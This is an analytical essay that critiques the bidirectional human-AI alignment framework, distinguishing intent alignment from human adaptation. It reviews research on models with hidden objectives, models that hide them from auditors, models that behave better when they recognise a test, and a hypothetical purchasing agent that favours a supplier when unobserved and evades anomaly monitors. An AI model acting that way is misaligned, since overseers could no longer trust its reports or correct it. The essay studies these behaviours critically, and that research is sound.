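Intent alignment, the narrow meaning of the word, comes from Paul Christiano, who once led the alignment team at OpenAI. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Critics who use the word in his sense can object that the framework's wider meaning draws attention away from a system's motives. (A "motive" here is a goal that explains a system's behaviour, and doesn't imply that the system has feelings.)

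### What a system is trying to do

Christiano's definition of alignment depends on what a system is "trying" to do. If an assistant goes to buy apples because it thinks its owner likes them, although she prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned because it is trying to do what she wants. On his definition, an aligned system can also make moral mistakes or misjudge people's psychology. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he described a stereotypical bad case in which a system works at cross purposes to humanity because it wants the future to contain a lot of paperclips.

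Christiano left mistakes out of the definition for practical reasons. He thought the problems a broader definition would add were much less urgent and would probably need very different techniques. Either claim could be wrong. If one training method fixed both misunderstandings and bad aims, there would be less reason to separate them.

His definition also leaves open why a system is trying to help. One system might share its operator's values, while another might help in return for something, as a contractor works for a wage. Both fit the definition today, but the second might stop helping when the arrangement no longer suits it.

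A system can end up with the wrong aim through a failure of outer alignment or of inner alignment. Suppose developers train a customer-service model to earn high ratings. If customers give high ratings to flattery, the developers have specified the wrong purpose, which is a failure of outer alignment. Now suppose they find a way to reward the model only for solving the customer's problem. If the conversations that solve problems during training are usually short, and the model learns to aim for short conversations instead, that is a failure of inner alignment. Aiming for short conversations and aiming to solve problems produce the same behaviour until a customer has a problem that takes a long time to solve.

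A system's aims matter more as it becomes more capable. A more capable assistant is more likely to work out that its owner prefers oranges, so capability tends to reduce honest mistakes. But a system that aims to make paperclips becomes more dangerous as it gets better at planning, and its aim may also become harder to detect. Shen and colleagues mention the concern that advanced systems will seek power once deployed, even though nobody noticed the tendency during training.

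### One word for two relations

On the AI side of the framework, "align" means that a system's values should match people's. The human side doesn't require a match, and some of its successes don't produce one. For example, the framework puts ethical audits under "Align Humans with AI". An auditor who shows that a hiring system discriminates, and persuades the company to withdraw it, has done this work very well, even though she and the system have not come to match in any way.

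In the 2024 version of the framework paper, Shen and colleagues wrote that when an AI system is not aligned with humans, people should adjust their confidence in it to fit its capability and track record. They called this "Re-Calibrating Cognition to Align with AI". The advice is sensible, but calling it alignment means that a person can be aligned, in this wider sense, with a system that isn't aligned with her.

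The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a similar difference in *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list.

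The AI side of the framework treats people's values like the shopping list, so a system that doesn't fit them needs to change. Much of the human side treats people's beliefs like the detective's list, which has to be corrected when it doesn't match the facts, in this case facts about the system. Treating the two as one achievement because both are called alignment would be a jingle fallacy. Progress on one side isn't progress on the other, so the two can't be added into one total.

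### A misinformed user and a hidden aim

Suppose a woman with kidney disease asks a health assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. She believes it can see her medical records, but it can't. The assistant tries to help, doesn't realise what she believes, and recommends a dose that is safe for most adults. It is aligned by Christiano's definition, but its advice may still seriously harm her.

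Research on the human side could prevent this, for example by finding a way to show users what the assistant can see. Designing the assistant to ask about other illnesses could also help. Good aims are therefore not enough for safety. Some alignment researchers have raised the more worrying possibility that a system sincerely trying to help could produce wrong but extremely persuasive arguments. People would then need good judgement of their own.

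Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. Staff check 1,000 of its orders, find mistakes in 2 per cent, and rely on it accordingly. But the agent has picked up an unintended aim of favouring one supplier whenever it expects no one to compare prices. The staff are wrong about the agent even though their trust matches everything they have observed.

More checking of the same kind wouldn't help them. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance at the start that the agent had such an aim. Bayes' rule gives the chance after the staff have seen its record:

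P(hidden aim | record) = P(hidden aim) × P(record | hidden aim) / P(record)

The agent behaves normally whenever it expects a check, so the record is equally likely with or without the hidden aim. The last two terms therefore cancel, and the chance of a hidden aim is still 1 per cent after 1,000 orders or a million. The record is much better evidence about carelessness. An agent that got 10 per cent of its orders wrong would have made about 100 mistakes in 1,000 orders instead of 20, so the staff can be confident that theirs isn't that careless.

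A defender of the framework can object that these staff don't have calibrated trust, because trust should match how reliable a system is, including when nobody is checking. Lee and See had already said that trust should take account of a machine's purpose. The objection is right, but the staff can't reach that kind of trust by thinking more critically about the orders they have seen. They would need surprise checks, or someone who can find out what the agent is aiming at.

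In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well people can uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained a language model to score highly with the reward model used in its training by exploiting that reward model's quirks, even when users would not like the result. For example, the language model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, did not.

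Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The researchers also planted the objective, so the experiment doesn't show how often models acquire one by accident. But it suggests that someone who only talks to a model can miss an objective that better-equipped investigators can find.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported how often models took "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. OpenAI's o3 model did so in 13 per cent of tests, and further training reduced this to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often identified the situation as a test, and covert actions were less common when it did. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in situations that a model does not identify as tests. The test situations were artificial, so the percentages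 do not show how often the model deceived its ordinary users.

### How a shared name could mislead

Sartori's idea of conceptual stretching can be turned into an argument against the framework:

1. The framework uses "alignment" both for work on what AI systems are trying to do and for work on how people understand and adapt to them.
2. Credit, money and claims of progress go to work that has the name "alignment".
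3. People will therefore take progress on the second kind of work for progress on the first.

The first step is true by the framework's definition, and there is some evidence for the second. In a post, Jessica Hullman notes that alignment is the topic of papers, workshops and funding calls. She calls it the fashionable term for people who want to nod to lofty goals, and her examples include both respecting users' needs and avoiding existential risk. One reader commented that alignment is the difference between an AI that can copy a strawberry cell by cell and one that can do so without destroying the world. Another was mainly concerned that developers test for too few kinds of gender bias. A funding call for "alignment" could attract applications from people with either concern.

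*The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, gives further examples. It reports that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranked technical work on AI alignment as the most valuable career path and used "alignment" and "safety" interchangeably. It also says Anthropic's product pages are full of references to the company's alignment work.

The essay mainly argues that commercial pressure turns alignment into product development. In preference training, judges pick the more helpful, honest and harmless answer. The essay compares this method, which produces a chatbot that people will pay for, to a focus group. It says developers end up asking how to make a chatbot that "sounds good" rather than one that is good. As an example, its author asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Both called her Mei and made her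 shy and studious, although their developers had trained them to avoid offensive language.

That example shows that polite models can still repeat stereotypes, but it is only one prompt. The essay infers the effect of commercial pressure from companies' incentives and doesn't measure how they divide their research budgets. It also describes the 2023 model Llama 2 as recent, so it is a poor guide to what laboratories do now. Still, it identifies a plausible way for the word "alignment" to mislead, because a chatbot can become more pleasant to use without anyone finding out what its goals are.

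Richard Ren and colleagues tested a similar suspicion in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general capabilities, and found that more capable models scored higher on many of the benchmarks. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as an advance in safety, which they call "safetywashing". The correlations don't show that any company did this on purpose. They also don't make the benchmarks worthless, because a more capable health assistant might well have asked about kidney disease.

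These examples make the second step plausible, but they concern product quality and general capability, which people were already calling alignment or safety, rather than bidirectional alignment. There is no well-known case of a laboratory presenting a course in AI literacy as evidence that its models have good aims. To test the third step directly, researchers could describe the same course to two groups of policymakers, as "alignment research" to one and "user education" to the other, and ask both how much it reduces the risk that an AI system will deceive its operators. If the first group estimated a larger reduction, the label would be misleading people.

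The framework paper contains a milder version of the mistake. Shen and colleagues define inner alignment as making sure that a system learns desirable internal goals. They say that researchers have made significant efforts on inner alignment, while designers still struggle with outer alignment. As examples of work on inner alignment, they cite the training method of Ouyang and colleagues and the evaluation by Santurkar and colleagues. Both groups judged models by their answers. Neither study establishes what goals a model has learned, because a model could give the same answers for other reasons.

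"Efforts" is a weaker word than "success", and training on human preferences is partly an attempt to give a model the right goals. But a reader could easily conclude that inner alignment is the problem closer to being solved. This confusion comes entirely from the AI half of the framework, not the human half.

The framework separates work on AI from work on people, whereas these critics want to separate what a system does from what it is trying to do. Neither the framework's four research questions nor the six goals of alignment that Shen and colleagues took from Gabriel include that distinction. All six goals are about what the system does, so an agent with a hidden aim could meet any of them for as long as it expected someone to check.

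### Deception and power in the framework's papers

The review behind the framework was not designed to find research on AI motives. It excluded studies with no interaction between people and AI. Shen and colleagues defined interaction broadly enough to include labelling training data, so research on preference training could qualify. A study that tested a model for hidden aims in a simulated office, with no human participants, would apparently be excluded. Shen and colleagues didn't apply the rule strictly, since they cite a study in which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used one language model to simulate the tools another can use, then looked for risky behaviour.

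Another limit is more serious. In the 2024 version, the team says that for alignment research it analysed models' outputs and not the "intermediate representations" inside their neural networks, where researchers often look for evidence of a model's goals. This is reasonable, since a review has to stop somewhere, but it means that the review's list of neglected topics can't be used to judge whether researchers are neglecting motives.

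The papers do discuss the danger outside the review. Both versions mention that badly aligned AI could threaten human existence, and that language models have sought money, resources and influence in text-based social environments. Under "Safeguarding Co-adaptation", Shen and colleagues propose checking a system's honesty by relating its behaviour to activity inside its network, which they compare to a polygraph test. The comparison is not very reassuring, because psychologists have found little evidence that polygraphs detect lies accurately.

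On the human side, they recommend practice exercises for the people who supervise AI, displays that show what a system is doing, and automatic monitors that learn its normal behaviour and flag departures from it. Such a monitor could catch a system that starts copying files it has never touched before. It would probably miss the purchasing agent, because the agent has favoured the same supplier from the beginning and overpaying is part of its normal behaviour.

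Two other passages blur the distinction Christiano wanted to keep. In one, Shen and colleagues say that systems may intentionally mislead people by "generating plausible fabrications". But a chatbot that invents a reference may only be guessing badly, like the assistant that bought apples. Developers can reduce bad guesses by giving a model better information, but that would not help with a model that meant to mislead.

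The other passage is about power. Schwartz's theory of values includes power among the things people care about, and Shen and colleagues give power-seeking as an example of a value that may be undesirable in AI. This makes it look like one unwanted value among many. They describe the danger better under "Safeguarding Co-adaptation", as actions that a system takes as a means to its final goal. If that goal were to make paperclips, money and computers would be useful to the system even if it did not value power, so training it to stop expressing a liking for power would not remove its reason to seek it.

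This material is less prominent in the 2025 version. The explanations of inner alignment and existential risk were near the start of the main text in 2024, but are in an appendix in 2025. Conference papers have page limits, and the table of alignment goals moved to the appendix too, so the move doesn't mean that Shen and colleagues lost interest in these dangers. "Safeguarding Co-adaptation" is still in the main text as the last of three challenges for future research. But the conclusion lists the three challenges as specification gaming, scalable oversight and dynamic alignment. Scalable oversight partly overlaps with safeguarding co-adaptation, but someone who read only the abstract and conclusion would not learn that the paper discusses deception.

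### Replies to the worry

Supporters can point out that "alignment" was a broad word long before 2024. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wanted a more neutral term than "Friendly AI", which suggested that the problem was only to give a system good values. They used "alignment" for the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct. In 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote about aligning a system's values with those of the people around it. Christiano adopted his narrower meaning in 2017, after an email discussion with people at MIRI that he later thought he had misunderstood. Some alignment researchers complained that he was the one causing confusion.

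By 2024, machine-learning conferences were holding alignment workshops on subjects as different as human feedback and the similarity of internal representations across minds and machines. The word "alignment" was therefore already imprecise when Shen and colleagues broadened it. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano said that he had no strong view on whether "alignment" should refer to the problem of AI motives, but that the problem needed a term to distinguish it from others, such as understanding what humans want. "Intent alignment" makes that distinction well, and researchers can use it whether or not they adopt the bidirectional framework.

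The reply works less well as a defence of widening the word further. The older meanings covered different properties of an AI system, but they were all about getting the system right. The human side of the framework adds successes in which the system doesn't change, such as a doctor learning not to use it for children. This makes the phrase "alignment progress" less informative, even if it was never very informative.

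Another reply is that people can't oversee AI systems without skill and understanding. In the 2024 version, Shen and colleagues say that the two-way view helps people "interactively identify risky AI intentions" while a system is in use, not only in short tests. If so, the human side is part of the solution to the problem that critics say it hides. Someone has to interpret test results, notice when an explanation doesn't make sense, and have the authority to switch a system off.

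The Anthropic experiment supports this reply up to a point. People found the hidden objective, which took considerable skill, but the successful teams were specialists who could examine the model's internals or its training data. A course that taught the public to think critically about chatbots would probably not have helped the team that could only exchange messages with the model. The reply therefore supports research on training auditors and on tools that help them understand a model, but not all research on the human side. Studies of how AI affects employment are valuable for other reasons, but they have little to do with discovering a system's aims, and supporters could say so without weakening their case.

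Supporters can also argue that harm depends both on the system and on how people use it. The 2024 version quotes Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who wrote that the interaction of technical and social components "determines whether risk manifests". Similarly, according to the essay in The Gradient, every story in which AI destroys humanity depends on people having handed important decisions to it, or given it direct access to things like money and power grids. A hospital that doesn't let an assistant issue prescriptions limits the damage that bad aims could do, even if it doesn't know what the assistant's aims are.

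This is a good reason to study institutions and users, and alignment researchers can neglect it. But companies now routinely give AI agents access to code, files and the internet, because an agent without access isn't much use. How much access is safe depends partly on what the agent would do with it. A capable system might also get around the limits people set. Careful use reduces the risk from bad aims, but it doesn't show whether a system has them.

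"Road safety" is a similarly broad term, covering both a car's brakes and its driver's training. It causes little confusion because mechanics test brakes separately and nobody accepts a driving certificate as proof that the brakes work. A broad use of "alignment" could be just as harmless if developers who claimed progress on it also had to report whether and how they had tested what their systems were trying to do.

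## Whether the framework predicts anything of its own

Most of what Shen and colleagues have published about the framework is classification or advice, which can be more or less useful but contains no predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For example, they recommend that researchers forecast how human values will evolve, so that developers can prepare AI systems for the changes, but they don't make such a forecast themselves. Their argument does, however, depend on some testable claims about what happens when people and AI adapt to each other.

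### Three predictions

Shen and colleagues call the two directions of alignment "interconnected" and think that work on both could help with problems such as specifying what people want. This implies that a human-AI team should do better if developers both adapt the system to its user and teach the user about the system than if they do only one of these.

According to the framework, AI changes people's actions and values, so developers need to keep updating their systems. This implies that a system that suits its users at release will suit them less well later, even if the system stays the same.

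A less explicit prediction, about hidden faults, follows from the framework's description of feedback loops between people and AI. If people learn to work around a fault, they may stop complaining about it, and the developer may think it is gone.

| Prediction | Result that would refute it | Older work that implies it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training: adapting both sides beats adapting one | Teams do just as well when only the system or only the user adapts | Assistance games, in which both players gain when the human teaches and the robot learns |
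| Drift: an unchanged system comes to suit its users less well | A system suits long-term users as well as it suits similar people who have just started | Carroll and Rosson's task-artifact cycle, and Carroll and colleagues' model of changeable preferences |
| Hidden faults: users' adaptation conceals errors | Experienced users report an unchanged fault as often as newcomers do | Parasuraman and Riley's account of people who rely on automation and stop checking it |

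Since older work implies all three, confirming them would not show that the framework had added anything. Refuting them would still count against it.

Researchers would need four groups to test joint training. Suppose teams finish 50 per cent of their tasks when developers change nothing, 60 per cent when they adapt only the system, and 60 per cent when they train only the user. If doing both raises this to 70 per cent, the two gains have added up, as they might for any two useful measures. A result of 80 per cent would mean that each change made the other more effective, which would give "interconnected" a definite meaning.

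The result could also be 60 per cent, because a user has less to gain from training if designers have already made the machine easy to understand. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman's idea that either side can close the gap between user and machine makes this quite plausible. Shen and colleagues don't say which result they expect. Yuan and colleagues' scout experiment is some evidence that the two sides help each other, but it predates the framework.

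To test for drift, researchers would have to compare long-term users with newcomers. Suppose people approve of 80 per cent of an assistant's answers at release and only 70 per cent a year later, although the developer has not changed it. If newcomers also approve of 70 per cent, the cause is probably something other than use, such as out-of-date facts or better rival products. If newcomers still approve of 80 per cent, using the assistant has probably changed the long-term users. Long-term users' approval might instead rise, because people can come to like what they are used to and those who dislike a product tend to leave. Researchers could avoid the bias from people leaving by giving the assistant to a random half of a group and then asking everyone to rate its answers.

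Hospital nurses who dictate notes to a transcription program might learn to spell out the drug names it mishears, which would hide the fault. Error reports would fall, and a manager could conclude that the program had improved, until a temporary nurse said a drug name normally and the program misheard it.

### A simulation in which both sides adapt

*Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) comes closest to testing joint training, although in a simulation. Li and Song argue that preference training treats human thinking as fixed, and propose a method called Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA) in which both the human and the AI change.

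Their main task, MapTalk, takes place on a grid of 64 squares with obstacles. The AI can move but sees only the nine squares around it. Its partner sees the whole map but has to guide it with short messages, such as a compass direction or a number from 1 to 4. The team earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 0.05 for each unit of message. An attempt ends after 80 steps.

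A neural network played the human. BiCA trains it alongside the AI, and three further networks help them:

- a protocol generator, which develops a code for the AI's messages
- a representation mapper, which translates the simulated human's internal representation of the situation into the AI's
- an instructor, which decides when to give the simulated human some guidance

Both partners learn by reinforcement, but Li and Song limit how far each may move from the way it behaved at the start. They measure this movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

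D(π ‖ π₀) = sum over actions a of π(a) × ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

Here π₀(a) is the probability that a partner would originally have taken action a in a given situation, and π(a) is the probability now. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. Each partner has a budget, τ, and going over it adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

penalty = λ_AI × max(0, D_AI − τ_AI) + λ_human × max(0, D_human − τ_human)

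The weights λ rise while a partner is over budget and fall while it is under. Other penalties discourage complicated codes, mismatched representations and frequent interventions by the instructor.

Suppose the AI originally turned left at a junction half the time and right half the time. If it now turns left 70 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.08. At 90 per cent it is about 0.37. With an illustrative budget of 0.2, the first change would incur no penalty, while the second would exceed the budget by 0.17. The divergence would be the same if the AI had shifted towards right turns by the same amount, so a KL budget limits how much a partner changes, regardless of whether the change is for better or worse.

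Li and Song could also set a budget for how much the human side changed, because their human was simulated. A developer cannot add a penalty to a real user's learning. She could estimate how far users had moved from their old habits and restrain the AI system when they passed a limit, but she would still have to choose that limit.

### What the reported gains measure

Li and Song compared BiCA with a baseline in which only the AI adapted:

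| Measure in MapTalk | Both adapt | Only the AI adapts | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reached the goal | 85.5% | 70.3% | +21.6% |
| Average number of steps | 53.8 | 59.7 | −9.9% |
| Cognitive Complementarity Metric | 82.2% | 56.3% | +46.0% |
| Mutual adaptation rate | 89.6% | 27.2% | +230% |
| Protocol convergence | 84.3% | 19.5% | +332% |

The most concrete result is the first, a gain of 15.2 percentage points in reaching the goal.

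The paper's abstract also claims a "46% synergy improvement". This figure is the rise in the Cognitive Complementarity Metric from 56.3 to 82.2, not a 46 per cent gain in team performance. The metric is a weighted average of diversity (how little the two partners' representations duplicate each other) and synergy. The synergy score gives 70 per cent of its weight to how the team performs compared with its better member and 30 per cent to how much the partners' agreement improves. The paper doesn't give the weight on diversity, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 46 per cent came from better teamwork.

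Li and Song claim 23 per cent better robustness "out of distribution", meaning in conditions unlike those in training. They define a safety score for such conditions that combines success, collisions and how well the system's confidence matches its results. But the 23 per cent figure appears only in the abstract and conclusion, and they don't say whether it refers to this score or to success alone.

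They also claim that emergent protocols, the codes the partners developed in training, outperformed handcrafted ones by 84 per cent. No results table supports that figure either, and the paper doesn't describe any handcrafted code or say what outperforming one means. The nearest number in the tables is 84.3 per cent for protocol convergence, which measures whether the partners settled on a shared code, not whether that code was better than a handcrafted one.

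The success rate is hard to interpret because Li and Song's baseline freezes the simulated human and also removes the protocol generator, the mapper and the instructor. BiCA may have done better because both partners adapted, because they had a better protocol, or because one of them had an instructor. A fairer baseline would keep all three networks and freeze only the simulated human. The large gains in mutual adaptation and protocol convergence are even less informative, since a team will score low on mutual adaptation if one partner cannot adapt.

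Another problem is that 15 variants of BiCA, with different settings or components, reached the goal in only 3 to 16 per cent of attempts, compared with 85.5 per cent in the main result. Li and Song don't explain the gap. Their appendix describes 500 attempts per variant, but every overall success rate in its table is a multiple of 1/32, as if each came from 32 attempts. If so, the best variants succeeded five times and the worst once, which is too few to tell which parts of BiCA matter.

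The simulated human is also a poor substitute for a person. It had a 10 per cent chance of updating its code whenever it received a message from the AI or guidance from the instructor, and it garbled 5 per cent of its own messages. It could not get bored, forget the code overnight or decide to go somewhere else. In their review, Shen and colleagues excluded studies in which agents learn by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents, because those agents adapt too closely to their training partners and work poorly with people. The same concern applies to BiCA because its two partners trained together, although they are different networks.

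In a second task, the AI suggested where to look in a map of simple computer-generated shapes, and its partner clicked on points to find shapes that scored well. Li and Song report a correlation of 0.59 between the preferences the system predicted and the partner's actual ones. But they give no results for a one-sided version, so the task can't show whether two-sided adaptation helped.

*Co-Alignment* does not cite Shen and colleagues. Li and Song draw on research into teams of learning agents and the codes these agents develop, and they credit the 2016 assistance game with beginning to explore two-way adaptation. Their simulation fits the framework, but they could have designed it without the framework.

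### People who learn a machine's bias

Psychologists have better evidence about what happens to real people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 50 people looked at arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgements, which then classified 65 per cent of new arrays as more sad.

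A different group of 50 people then did the task. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own judgement, saw the classifier's, and could change their answer. The main measure was the judgement they gave before seeing the classifier's answer to that array. They chose "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before working with the classifier and 56.3 per cent of the time while working with it, a large effect (0.84 standard deviations). By the last block of trials, they chose it 61.4 per cent of the time.

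Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with people in place of the classifier, and the bias did not grow. People at the end of the human chain chose "more sad" 51.5 per cent of the time, not significantly different from their starting rate of 50.6 per cent. Participants changed their answer in only 11 per cent of disagreements with another person, compared with 33 per cent of disagreements with the classifier. Part of this difference was due to the classifier being labelled as an AI. When participants were told it was a human, its bias still spread, but less.

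The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced a bias of 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If the faces contain no clue to the label and 53 per cent of the labels are "more sad", always giving that answer is right 53 per cent of the time, and no other strategy does better.

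Something similar could happen when developers train a chatbot on people's choices. If raters chose the longer of two answers 53 per cent of the time and had no other preference, the chatbot would get the most approval by always giving long answers. Training would thus amplify the raters' slight preference, and users might then get used to long answers.

The face experiment also complicates the prediction about drift, because people moved towards the classifier. Their rate of "more sad" answers was about 15 percentage points below the classifier's at first and 4 points below by the last block. If alignment means that people and a system match, they became more aligned. But their bias also grew from almost none to more than 11 points. A developer who tracked only agreement between users and her system would have recorded an improvement.

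This result is compatible with drift in some senses, since the classifier fitted people's original judgements less well than their later ones, and the later judgements were worse. To make a prediction that could fail, a supporter of the framework would have to say in advance whether a system should fit the users as they were, the users as they are now, or the facts. Carroll and colleagues raised almost the same question with their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

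### Good and bad influence

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. Everyone worked with three algorithms. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 points too high on average, and one was erratic but had no consistent bias. People gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it.

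People's average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points with the biased algorithm, and their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with the accurate one. Both effects were fairly small, at around 0.3 standard deviations, but were larger in follow-up experiments where people worked with only one algorithm for longer.

Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally. This is evidence for part of the hidden-faults prediction. Someone who doesn't notice that a system has changed her judgement is unlikely to report the change, and as her judgements come to resemble the system's, she will disagree with it less often and have less reason to suspect it. However, the experiment didn't test whether people report fewer faults, and no participant used the algorithms for more than a short session.

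Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the pictures showed white men. Participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28 to 27 per cent.

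The researchers call this a feedback loop, but they did not test a complete one. In the face experiment, the classifier learned from one group and influenced another, but the researchers did not retrain it on the second group's judgements to see whether the bias kept growing. They also did not establish how long the bias lasts.

The experimenters say they predicted their results by combining research on how algorithms amplify bias with research on how people learn from feedback. Shen and colleagues can cite the experiments as support for studying both sides, but they would be fitting the results to the framework afterwards.

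### Studies that last longer

Drift and hidden faults may take months to appear, and most studies are short. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on AI systems that sense what people are doing and adjust to it. In seven, people and AI adapted to each other. In 20, only one side adapted, and in 23, neither did. Only 11 observed more than one episode of use. The reviewers chose works to cover as many techniques as possible, and some are benchmarks or theory, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the field.

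Experiments on mutual adaptation go back to at least 2005, but many have been very small. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* lists a 2005 experiment on a navigation system and a 2009 experiment on rehabilitation robots, each with seven participants. Experiments this small can show that two-way adaptation is possible, but seldom that it works better than a good one-sided method.

Researchers who test joint training should also test people and AI systems working alone. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments and found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. If the AI system does better by itself, training it and its user to work together may be the wrong solution. *Co-Alignment* avoids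 this difficulty because in MapTalk only one partner can see the whole map and only the other can move.

In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers did not control how much people used it, and lonely people may turn to chatbots more. The study was about users' wellbeing and didn't test whether ChatGPT came to suit them less well.

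Researchers would have to randomly assign people to one-sided or two-sided adaptation to test joint training properly, and follow them for months to test drift. No well-known study from 2025 or 2026 does both, though a less prominent one may.

### When adaptation is the harm

Critics can object that adapting to AI may be a harm to prevent rather than a goal. In the face experiment, for example, people successfully adapted to a biased machine, and it would have been better if they hadn't.

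A study of doctors raises the same worry outside the laboratory. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started using AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of these procedures before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. They may have come to depend on the AI, but the study was not randomised, and other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain the fall. If dependence is the cause, a hospital would not notice it while the AI was running, because the AI would find the growths that the doctors missed.

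People may also welcome a harmful influence. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. AI that flattered people made them less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, yet they trusted it more and preferred it.

Shen and colleagues can reply that the human side of their framework is meant to support human agency. In the 2024 version, they wrote that a two-way view puts people "in a position of agency". In the 2025 version, they ask researchers to keep examining how AI affects people's values and abilities, and to help people use advanced AI without losing their jobs or sense of purpose. A doctor who loses her skill, or a user who absorbs a machine's bias without noticing, would then be a case where the framework's goal was not met.

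This reply answers the charge that the framework recommends every kind of adaptation, but it also makes the framework harder to test. If a supporter counts every good change in people as agency and every bad change as something else, no result can count against the claim that the human side is beneficial. In the dot experiment, people probably learned from the accurate and the biased algorithm in much the same way, and they misjudged how much each had affected them. A definition of agency would have to distinguish the two cases by something other than their outcomes.

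Asking users whether they approve of a change in their behaviour won't show whether it is an improvement, since Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the AI that flattered them. Li and Song acknowledge that AI systems that shape people's behaviour raise ethical questions, but their KL budget would limit an improvement as much as a deterioration of the same size.

One could define agency as people's ability to resist a system's bad influence while still learning from its good influence. Researchers could test this by repeating the dot experiment after teaching half the participants to think critically about algorithms. Glickman and Sharot suggest a similar test of whether making people aware of AI's influence would reduce it. If the training protected people from the biased algorithm but let them keep learning from the accurate one, it would have supported their agency in this sense.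 If it reduced both effects equally, it would only have made them more suspicious. Lee and See's work on calibrated trust already implies that training should aim for the first result, so the experiment would not make the framework original, but it would give its supporters a claim about agency that could prove false.

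## Whether the framework yields new methods and measures

A framework that predicts little can still be useful if it leads researchers to run different studies. Shen and her collaborators have produced a list of values and two tests that draw on the same psychological theory. Other researchers have proposed treating interfaces as a kind of alignment work.

### A longer list of values

Shen and colleagues built their list by collecting the values that the papers in their review had studied and matching them to Schwartz's theory. They found no papers on at least 26 of the 69 values. A developer who has tested a model only for fairness and helpfulness could use the list to find neglected values, such as loyalty or protecting the environment. Some gaps matter less, such as "clean", which Schwartz defined as neat and tidy, because few people need that from a chatbot.

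The values added for AI tools fall into two types. "Usability" includes accessibility, convenience and adaptability, while "human-likeness" includes transparency, autonomy and awareness. Transparency is an odd fit for "human-likeness", because a spreadsheet that shows its formulas is transparent but nothing like a person.

The usability values also fit poorly with the definition that Shen and colleagues take from Schwartz, in which a value is a belief about desirable goals or conduct that "transcends specific situations". Wanting a convenient tool is more like a product requirement. Schwartz tested his theory on people in 20 countries, but Shen and colleagues took their additions from research papers. They would need a similar survey to show that people treat usability as a value, as they do honesty. In their own tests of values, they use only Schwartz's original 56.

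### Comparing people's values with a model's

*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) compared the values of people and language models. The researchers recruited 112 people in seven countries and gave each a short description of an AI assistant helping with healthcare, education, writing or public spending. Participants rated, from −2 to 2, how far they agreed that the assistant should align with each of 56 values, or marked the value as irrelevant. The researchers then asked five models about the same values and averaged the answers to eight differently worded prompts for each question.

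People often endorsed national security as a value, for example, while the models largely rejected it. In written comments, many people said that values such as wealth and ambition had nothing to do with AI, and 28 said that AI should stay subordinate to humans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average alignment scores ranged from 0.405 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.529 for DeepSeek-R1.

Those scores are easy to misread. They are F1 scores, and because of how the researchers coded the answers, they count only agreement about values that both sides reject:

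F1 = 2 × values both reject / (values people reject + values the model rejects)

Suppose people reject 10 of the 56 values and a model also rejects 10, but only 5 values are on both lists. They agree on 46 values, or 82 per cent, yet the F1 score is 0.5. Now suppose people in another country reject only 2 values, and the model rejects those 2 and 8 others. Agreement rises to 86 per cent, but the F1 score falls to 0.33.

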